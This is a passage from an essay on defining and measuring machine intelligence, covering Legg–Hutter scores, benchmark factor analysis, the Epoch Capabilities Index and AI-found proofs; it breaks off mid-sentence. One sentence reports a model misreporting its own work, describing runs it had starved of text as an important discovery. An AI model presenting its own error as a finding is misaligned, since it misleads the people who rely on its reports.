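A toy case shows how the choice of reference machine can affect a ranking. Suppose that only two environments exist, a maze and a card game, and that there are two agents, Ada and Bo. Ada's expected reward is 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and Bo's is the reverse. On the first reference machine, the maze's program is one bit long and the card game's is three bits long, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On the second machine, the lengths are swapped.

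| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | Ada's score | Bo's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.4 + 0.025 = 0.425 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Second | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.025 + 0.4 = 0.425 |

Ada is more than twice as intelligent as Bo on the first machine and less than half as intelligent on the second, although neither of them has changed. Celsius and Fahrenheit, by contrast, give different numbers but always rank objects in the same order, from coldest to hottest.

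Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect could be and described their results as "entirely negative".

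AIXI also needs a reference machine, which determines its beliefs before it has seen anything. Leike and Hutter constructed one that makes AIXI almost certain that it will go to "hell", meaning zero reward forever, if it departs from a particular routine. While AIXI follows the routine, it sees the same things whether or not hell exists, so it never gets evidence against the belief. It will risk departing only if it expects almost no reward from the routine. If the task is to predict a string of zeros and ones, and the routine gets one digit in three right, AIXI will keep getting one in three right, even though tossing a coin would get about half right.

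A pure predictor can't get stuck in this way because it receives the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent that always takes the left-hand door gets no information about what is behind the other one.

On an ordinary reference machine, an AIXI with these beliefs can score about as badly as any agent can. Leike and Hutter also proved the converse, that for any version of AIXI, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost zero while other agents score almost 1. That machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to permanent reward. And for any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it gets nearly the top score.

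In the toy case, the weights wouldn't have mattered if Ada had earned more in both environments, because she would have come first on both machines. Leike and Hutter proved that a superintelligence can't be ahead of people in this way across all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently, there is some environment that, after their first difference, rewards one of them forever and the other never. Nobody will meet such an environment, but the sum includes it because it is computable.

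A defender of the measure can reply that these reference machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has managed to say what a natural one would be. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do so by looking for a stable way to rank universal machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that none exists. Hutter had earlier suggested accepting only machines with a short interpreter on some trusted machine, but somebody would then have to choose the trusted machine.

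### No free lunch

If every possible problem had the same weight, a careful predictor would score no better than a careless one, although equal weighting might seem fairer. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a set of "no free lunch" theorems about equal weighting. Suppose someone sees two binary digits and has to predict a third. There are eight possible three-digit sequences, and whatever the first two digits are, one sequence continues with 0 and another with 1. A careful statistician will therefore be right for four of the eight, and so will a person who always says 0.

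*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* describes the general set-up, in which a learner knows nothing about a function except that every possible function is equally likely. AISafety.info's *what are the no free lunch theorems* explains that every learning algorithm then does equally well on average over all possible tasks. Some people have concluded from this that general intelligence is impossible.

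Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. The real world also doesn't resemble one drawn with equal probability from all possible worlds. In a world drawn that way, a child who burned her hand on a stove would learn nothing about what the stove would do next time.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts that the theorem leaves out how likely each problem is. His essay *superintelligence is a free lunch* (2017, since updated) relies on the broader principle that getting better at some things makes a brain or a network worse at others. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that withstands more heat than bacteria from deep-sea vents, is hardier than a tardigrade and hunts better than a pack of orcas. Such an organism, he writes, is "definable, but not possible". He thinks the Legg–Hutter measure likewise defines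 something nobody could build.

But one of Hoel's readers replied that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a point beyond which getting better at some problems means getting worse at others, but people may be far short of it. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that the trade-offs that limit evolved brains need not limit artificial ones. A machine could also beat every human at both Go and poker without playing either perfectly. Hoel has since conceded that single AI systems now do well at many tasks, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

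The theorem creates a difficulty that Legg and Hutter's reply doesn't remove. If equal weights make every agent tie, any ranking comes entirely from unequal weights, and Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of weights can put almost any agent near the top. So Legg and Hutter need a reason to prefer one set of weights.

### Whether the world favours simplicity

Legg and Hutter's reason is Occam's razor, which the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They call the word "simplicity" rather vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They would like scientists to consider reporting the predictions of every hypothesis that fits the evidence. They also cite recent work by Tom Sterkenburg, who defends Occam's razor in machine learning as a good means of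 learning, without assuming that the truth is simple.

The complaint about vagueness is partly right, because it is unclear how to choose the reference machine, but once someone has chosen one, simplicity has an exact meaning. The complaint about foundations is stronger. The formula assumes that a particular ten-bit hypothesis is more likely than a particular twenty-bit one. A defender can appeal to a weak form of Occam's razor that holds for any set of beliefs, but it implies only that almost all very long hypotheses are improbable. This is because nobody can spread belief evenly over an infinite list of hypotheses, and only a limited number can have a probability above one in a million.

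In decision theory, which Dominitz and Manski prefer, the first step is to discard any option if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. After that, they say, there is no single best way to choose, only reasonable ways. Leike and Hutter's result means that if every computable environment is possible, the first step discards no agents. Decision theory then can't rank a superintelligence above a program that does nothing without a further assumption.

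Dominitz and Manski's own example is missing data. Recent American election polls commonly have response rates below 2 per cent. Polling more people in the same way doesn't help, because the answers contain no information about how people who don't respond will vote. A pollster or a machine would have to assume something about them. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current types of AI will handle this better than people do, and they worry that AI may make things worse by filling the gaps with strong assumptions that nobody has checked. This limits what intelligence can do with a fixed set of data. It is less of a limit for a machine that can collect a different kind of data, such as official records, which is one of the remedies Dominitz and Manski recommend to people.

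### Repairs

Researchers have recently fixed other problems with the theory. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to pursue many goals besides collecting a reward signal. Another problem is that AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so none of the environments it considers contains an AIXI. Genewein and colleagues credit *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) with extending the theory to agents that are part of the world and share it with others like them.

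Neither repair removes the choice of reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses Leike and Hutter's hell as an example of how bad starting beliefs can keep AIXI from ever learning to act well. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still defines its starting probabilities relative to one fixed universal machine.

An older proposal was to make the agent explore more. In 2013 Tor Lattimore described an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine, but it has to try things it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter point out that the standard it meets is also strange. An agent can meet it by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference, because it then does as well as any agent could in that situation.

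Genewein and colleagues suggest choosing the weights to suit the real world. Researchers could limit the measure to tasks of present or future human interest, or keep all the environments and give more weight to those that resemble real data. This seems the most sensible approach, even though it gives up on a measure independent of human concerns.

Anyone who wanted to use the score for forecasting would have to do something like this anyway. Suppose the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long. Chess then adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ more to a perfect player's score than to the score of a player who always loses. That number has about three hundred zeros after the decimal point, and no practical measurement of the total score could detect it. Running a power grid or defeating an army presumably takes a much longer program than chess. A government that wants the score to reflect how well a machine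 would do these tasks has to put them on the list and give them weight.

### What a high score explains

Once somebody has chosen the tasks and their weights, "this machine is more intelligent than that one" is a definite claim that engineers could refute by testing both machines on a sample of the tasks. "Superintelligent" can then mean scoring far above any human organisation on the weighted tasks. This is much clearer than "virtually all domains of interest", and two people who disagree about whether a machine qualifies can find out whether they disagree about the machine or about the choice of tasks and weights.

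The measure still doesn't explain how the machine gets its results. Legg and Hutter left that out on purpose, treating intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, whatever those capacities turn out to be. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" whether an agent works like that, as long as it succeeds.

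Leike and Hutter prove that an agent using a finite lookup table could score as close to AIXI as anyone likes. The table would list AIXI's action for every situation that could arise up to some chosen step, and after that the agent would repeat one action forever. Later rewards count for so little in their version of the measure that this would hardly lower the score. The table would be enormous, and no known procedure could fill it in. But an agent that used it would score near the top of the scale without reasoning, planning or learning anything.

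Chen makes a related criticism of definitions based on success in many environments, arguing that successful adaptation is "more the result of intelligence than its definition" and that some of it has little to do with intelligence, as when birds migrate partly by instinct. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which isn't enough to build a modern engine. The comparison is fair to the theory, which does contain laws. For example, the number of mistakes Solomonoff's method makes in predicting a sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the sequence's shortest program. But thermodynamics also explains why a particular engine wastes heat, whereas an engineer couldn't work out from a machine's Legg–Hutter score alone why it had failed at a task or what to change.

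## The supersized machines parody and whether intelligence has a single scale

A Legg–Hutter score, with any choice of weights, ranks all agents from least to most intelligent. Kevin Kelly, who helped found *Wired* magazine, denied in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that any such ranking exists. He wrote that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

Kelly thinks most technical people picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses much higher, and a superintelligence higher still. But nobody, he points out, has a way to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet it is bad at most other things. Kelly thinks a mind combines many kinds of thinking. He expects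 engineers to invent kinds that don't exist in nature, just as they achieved flight with propellers and fixed wings, which no bird has. The resulting minds would be different from human minds, but not necessarily superior to them.

Kelly's own examples don't fit well with the word "meaningless". If squirrels beat people at remembering places and calculators beat them at arithmetic, then one mind can be better than another at something. He also predicts that no single AI will do everything better than people, just as no single machine today beats an average person at every physical task. Building such an AI would refute that prediction, so "better than people at everything" must mean something. Kelly's real disagreement with Bostrom is about whether anyone can build such an AI.

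### Seven proofs that no machine can be large

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* is a parody of arguments against superintelligence, though it doesn't name anyone who made them. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) offer seven mock proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human, while conceding that lamp posts already exceed people "in narrow dimensions". The paper appeared on 1 April 2017, about three weeks before Kelly's essay.

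One of the proofs is Kelly's argument with size in place of intelligence. Garfinkel and colleagues ask whether a machine has reached "human-level largeness" when it matches an average person's height, volume, or weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, and any machine will be larger than people on some and smaller on others. They conclude that predictions of supersized machines are "not even wrong".

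Another of the parody's proofs concerns "universal largeness". People can make themselves taller by standing on a chair or wider by putting on a thick sweater, and they have climbed on one another to reach heights of twelve metres. According to the proof, no law of physics limits this, so no machine could ever really be larger than a human. The target is presumably Deutsch's argument that people can match any mind by adding to their own speed and memory. The parody works against the claim about additions, because a person standing on a chair hasn't grown. It doesn't affect Deutsch's claim that minds become universal at a certain threshold, because size has no such threshold.

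Garfinkel and colleagues also point out that no machine could be larger than that machine and a human together, which mocks the view that AI can only ever supplement people. Kasparov promoted a version of chess in which each player consults a computer, and for some years such teams could beat the best programs. But even if a team always beat the machine, it wouldn't follow that the person alone could beat it. The argument about AI is weaker than the parody, because adding a person to a machine always adds volume, whereas an amateur who overrules a chess program will usually make the team play worse.

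A fourth proof attributes the fear of large machines to evolution. Our ancestors had good reason to watch out for bigger members of the tribe, who could hurt them or steal their mates, and the parody concludes from this that the fear is irrational and the belief behind it false. The psychologist Steven Pinker had written in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence, and the parody refers to "alpha males" in Silicon Valley. The proof doesn't show that such machines are impossible, because the origin of a fear doesn't settle whether the danger is real. People probably evolved to fear snakes, and some snakes are venomous. The parody leaves out Pinker's better point that being intelligent doesn't by itself make anyone want to dominate others.

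The other three proofs rely on the complexity of the human body, on a non-physical kind of largeness of people who are "living large", and on a page of quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem that breaks off just before the conclusion.

A blue whale is larger than a person, even though nobody has settled whether length, weight or volume is the true measure of size, and there is no exact size at which an animal becomes "large". Any form of argument that proves the whale is no larger must contain a mistake. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and "human-level" is vague, but those facts alone can't make "more intelligent" meaningless.

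The parody leaves open whether intelligence is enough like size for such comparisons to be useful. Every dimension of size has an agreed unit, and two people measuring the same object will get nearly the same answer. The dimensions also tend to increase together because of geometry. Doubling a statue's height while keeping its shape makes it eight times as heavy. This is why the whale is larger on nearly every measure. A lamp post and a hippopotamus are harder to compare, because the lamp post is taller but the hippopotamus is heavier. If mental skills are as loosely connected as height and weight are across such different things, most comparisons of minds will be hard in the same way.

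### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do, but they deny that anyone can turn it into a single number without arbitrary choices. Someone would have to divide all mental work into types of task, decide how much each type counts, score the system on each, and choose a formula to combine the scores. Reasonable people could make each of these choices in many ways. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will always give it a very different score. The choice of reference machine caused a similar problem for Legg and Hutter, but this one arises even with a short list of everyday tasks.

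Using people as the standard doesn't solve the problem. People learn languages easily and reason badly about abstract propositions, and the usual lists of important tasks reflect what people are good at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes shouldn't be the standard instead. By a dolphin's standard, people perform poorly in the sea, and almost any human plan would fail in interstellar space or inside the Earth's crust.

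Critics of the concept also doubt that intelligence is one property that a single number could measure. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes a lot of complex processing, as engineers found when they tried to reproduce it. It isn't obvious that this ability is part of the same property as the ability to solve word puzzles. In people, a high IQ score may go along with other abilities, but a language model that scores above average on the same test may have none of them.

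Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. They build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who pointed out that chatbots far exceeded people in some ways but struggled with tasks as basic as counting. A system can also be uneven within one field, combining an insight no person had with a mistake hardly any person would make.

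Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program will mislabel it. Critics often treat such mistakes as proof that a system isn't intelligent. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI methods, cited them as signs that the programs have only a superficial grasp of what they label. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would put a program far below people on a single scale of intelligence, but if intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake shows only that the program has a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and nobody takes optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

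Neither one bizarre failure nor one excellent score shows how broad a system's abilities are. Defenders of AI may call every failure "strange" and so make the claim of general ability impossible to refute. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this by basing generality on the range of tasks a system can do, so enough failures across enough kinds of task would count against the claim. A single blind spot can also matter a great deal when an opponent knows where it is. KataGo was a very strong Go player despite its trouble with rings of stones, but amateurs could use that weakness to beat it.

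Chilson and Schwitzgebel show that nobody can rank all minds without choosing how to weight different abilities. But some pairs of minds can be ranked without any weights, so their argument doesn't establish their conclusion that people should stop sorting AI into narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

### When weights don't matter

Suppose that three systems take the same three tests.

| | Mathematics | Law | Picture puzzles |
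|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| System Q | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| System R | 95 | 60 | 40 |

P beats Q on every test. Decision theorists say in such a case that P "dominates" Q. If the tests have positive weights *w*, P's weighted total exceeds Q's by

$$w_1(90-60) + w_2(80-70) + w_3(70-50)$$

Every term is positive, so P comes out ahead whatever the weights are. The units don't matter either, because the result depends only on who did better on each test. One test could be scored out of 100 and another could count seconds saved.

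P doesn't dominate R, because R is better at mathematics. But if law and picture puzzles count equally, R comes out ahead only when mathematics makes up more than five-sixths of the total, and anyone who ranks R above P would have to defend that weight. The ranking of Q and R is less secure, because R overtakes Q once mathematics counts for more than two-ninths.

Bostrom's definition comes close to saying that a superintelligence outperforms people in every domain of interest. Such a machine would be more intelligent than people under Model X, Model Y and any other model that gives those domains positive weight. The concept of superintelligence therefore does not need a single scale of intelligence, unless it is also used to say that one superintelligence is twice as intelligent as another. Bostrom's phrase "greatly exceeds" does require a unit, but the unit can differ by domain, such as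 the share of games won in chess and the time taken in programming.

Dominance depends on the list of domains. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can be ahead in every computable environment, and if the list is shorter, an objector can often add another domain, such as remembering acorns. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for a few exceptions, but someone must judge whether they are minor. A machine that surpassed people at everything except keeping its own power supply running would have a serious weakness, and judging how serious would again require weighing domains.

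Dominance would also be very rare if skills were unrelated. If two systems are equally likely to win at each of ten unrelated skills, the chance that one of them wins at all ten is 1 in 512. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". Researchers can measure how weak those correlations are.

### How much one factor explains

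Psychologists developed a statistical method called factor analysis to study the link that Spearman found between people's scores on different mental tests. Each test-taker can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for every test. If the points lie close to a straight line, a test-taker's position along the line is enough to estimate all of their scores fairly well. The "variance explained" is the share of the spread in scores that lies along the line. Researchers have recently applied this method to language models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as the tests.

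*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component explained 90 per cent of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60 per cent. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and all ten were strongly related to it. An earlier analysis reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) put the share at 65.6 per cent, although the researchers needed another factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

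*AI Cartography* (2026) describes the opposite assumption, that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, as naive but common to many leaderboards. These results count heavily against it. They also count against Kelly's argument that no design can be best at everything and that a general-purpose mind will do many things only passably. If getting better at one thing usually made a model worse at others, the scores would tend to move in opposite directions, but they rise together. Kelly could reply that a larger model may be better at everything than a smaller one, while engineers with a fixed budget still have to make trade-offs. Similarly, rich families spend more than poor ones on both food and housing, even though every family has to choose between them.

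The percentages are less impressive than they look, however, because they depend on which benchmarks are included. The five behind the 90 per cent figure include a programming test but not MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on those two tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the 75 per cent figure partly to a fault in current testing, because so many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

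Benchmark scores can also correlate because the models were released at different times. A school that tested pupils from six to sixteen would find that good spellers run faster, because older children do both better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gives the same warning about benchmarks, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on two benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

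A general factor also only summarizes correlations until someone finds out what causes them. Until then, saying that a model did well because it has a high general factor is another dormitive virtue. Model size and the amount of training are obvious candidates for the cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reviews an analysis of 29 models in which the largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In the analysis that found the 65.6 per cent factor, size accounted for only a quarter of the variation in that factor.

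A single scale that works for comparing machines with each other may not work for comparing them with people. Most people can solve the coloured-grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark, but without specialist training they do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions. Many language models have shown the reverse pattern. No single ordering of the benchmarks from easy to hard fits both groups, so a general factor among machines doesn't measure how far a machine is above or below a person.

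### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has nevertheless built a widely used scale for AI models. Its *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, as combining 41 benchmarks into one measure of "general capability". This makes it possible to compare old models, which were never run on the newer benchmarks, with new models, which get nearly full marks on the older ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

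Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which measures how sharply it separates models near its own level. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve as in Elo's chess ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model whose capability improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone.

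Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A score of 174 is 16 per cent higher than GPT-5's, but that doesn't make a model 16 per cent more capable, just as a day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 10. Both fixed points are machines, so a score alone doesn't show whether a model is better than people. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very good in its own field.

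The index can be used to predict roughly what a model will score on some benchmarks from its results on others, and those predictions could be wrong. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the scores implied by the index matched the actual scores on 39 benchmarks very closely. Epoch AI named the main pattern that the index didn't account for "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

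Epoch AI partly answers the complaint about arbitrary weights, because the statistical fit determines how much each benchmark counts. But people still choose the benchmarks. If Epoch AI added thirty tests of image recognition, the general capability that best fitted the data would shift towards vision. The research firm SemiAnalysis chose differently for its benchmark GDPx, which covers eleven fields where the firm expects advanced AI to matter most, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, but leaves out government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but calls Astra bad at software engineering. The two models are roughly tied on the ECI.

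Neither of their predecessors dominated the other. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and its 170 in mathematics was a record. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. With a later version of the index, Epoch AI can give the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 99 per cent for GPT-6 Astra over Fable 5.1. That probability concerns the general factor, so a company that wanted a model only for programming could accept it and still sensibly prefer Fable 5.1.

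### Epoch AI's own work

In autumn 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another, so a score of 100 per cent on a task would mean a model could take it over.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, both averaging 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, since a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their work, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 produced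 a chart too crowded to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow.

GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly the more capable of the two by the index, so a tie is slightly surprising. But it led by only two points in Lee's figures, which would correspond to at most four percentage points on a benchmark like WeirdML.

The test also has only 11 tasks, so a few unusual ones could hide a difference of that size. Some disagreement was to be expected anyway. Height is a big advantage in basketball, but it is a poor guide to which of two professionals will score more, because nearly all professionals are tall. Similarly, the ECI separates a 2023 model from a 2026 model very well, but it is much less useful for predicting which of two leading models will do a particular job better.

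The kind of task probably matters as well. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgement. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so an index built from them can miss differences in judgement. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a related problem with benchmarks of economically useful work, for which tests of how benchmarks fit together and tests of what they predict give conflicting results.

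The gaps in the best models are also becoming harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 was almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still fell well behind people in some important areas. Simple errors and invented facts were no longer the main problem. This fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction of an uneven profile, although the weaknesses are now much less basic than mistaking strawberries for poodles.

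In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported on six models, including the two then at the top of the index. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. People still did better than the models on every task in the test, so the comparison needed no index or weights. But Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

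## Whether people can understand superhuman chess and machine-made proofs

Epoch AI's staff could mark the models' work because they could do it better themselves. No chess player has played better than the best programs for roughly twenty years. Since September 2026, machines have solved mathematical problems that no specialist had been able to solve. These results partly test Deutsch's prediction that artificial scientists will never use ideas people are inherently incapable of understanding.

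### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Nobody taught it terms such as "pin" or "passed pawn", so any ideas it had about chess existed only as patterns of numbers in its neural network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched those patterns for ideas that people didn't already have and tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

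When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores several lines of play, choosing some and rejecting others. The researchers recorded the network's internal numbers for both the chosen and rejected lines. They looked for weighted combinations of these numbers that were consistently higher in the chosen lines, and treated each one as a possible concept.

Many of these concepts would have been familiar or useless, so the researchers filtered them. They counted a concept as new only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games captured it better than patterns from human games did. They also tested whether the concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. It passed only if, after training on a few positions that showed the concept strongly, the weaker version chose the stronger version's move more often in positions it hadn't seen.

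Four top grandmasters then took the pupil's place. Each tried to find the best move in a set of positions without help, studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for those positions, and then tried new positions that involved the same concepts. All four improved. They got no explanation in words, so they had to work out the concepts from the moves.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that people can learn some of this knowledge when it has been selected for being teachable. The study tested only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from practice. More importantly, the researchers had discarded every concept that the weaker program failed to learn, so the study leaves open how much of AlphaZero's other knowledge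 people could learn.

### Checking, following and finding

A mathematician can check a proof without understanding it. She can also understand a proof that she could never have found. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed the American Mathematical Society that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying two smaller numbers on a blackboard. His audience could check the multiplication in minutes, though Cole later said that finding the two numbers had taken him "three years of Sundays". Checking the multiplication didn't show anyone why those two numbers were the factors.

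Mathematicians now leave much of the checking to Lean, a programming language that lets a computer test whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof that passes is correct, provided that the theorem written in Lean is the one people meant. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers a mismatch between the written and intended theorems a greater worry than bugs in Lean. People can look for a mismatch by reading the statement of the theorem, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

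A patient person could check every step of a Lean proof by hand without understanding the whole, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Computer programs are similar in this respect. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that research on how people understand software may help with machine-made proofs. Letovsky once studied programmers by recording what they said aloud as they maintained code. A programmer who understands some code knows what each part is for and what will break if someone removes it. Someone who understands a proof knows the same sort of thing about its steps.

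Finding a proof can be vastly harder than following it, even when a person finds it. In 2019 Hao Huang proved the Sensitivity Conjecture, which had been open for about thirty years, in a few pages. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimated that finding the proof, counting everyone's attempts, was hundreds of thousands or millions of times as hard as fully understanding it. So when a machine finds a proof that people had missed for decades, that alone doesn't show that its thinking differs in kind from theirs.

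### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in 2009. It concerns polynomials, which are formulas that add and multiply their inputs, where every input is 0 or 1 and the result always lies between 0 and 1. The degree *d* is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any one term, and an input's influence is roughly how much the result tends to change when only that input changes. They conjectured that if the result varies appreciably, some input has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of *d*, however many inputs there are.

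This matters because the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its data *T* times is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can read the most influential input, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat. Once no influential input is left, the polynomial's value hardly varies, so the ordinary computer can estimate the chance of a "yes". So for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer on most inputs.

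A startup called Physical Superintelligence used its research system with an unreleased Anthropic model to work on the conjecture. The system had a complete proof on the third day, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), and later improved it twice. Every version passed Lean's checks. The exponent of *d* in the final version is about six.

The company gave the proof to four researchers who had earlier proved a special case. Their account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), is dated 7 November and is about 27 pages long. They used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof. They arranged it around four main steps, connected each step to existing work, and accepted a weaker final result to make the main ideas easier to see. This is good evidence that they followed the argument,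 since a person who could only check the steps wouldn't know which ones to simplify.

It is less clear how long experts needed to understand the proof, but it was probably weeks. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that the company had told him about the proof several weeks before announcing it. He had not yet understood it, but believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had understood it. He also thought people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years.

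### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Suppose someone planning a party has a list of conditions such as "Anna comes, or Ben comes, or Carl stays at home", each involving three people. Deciding whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions is an example of the problem 3-SAT. With *n* people there are 2ⁿ guest lists, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows. Faster methods exist, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it.

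On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Apart from a much smaller factor, it takes

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

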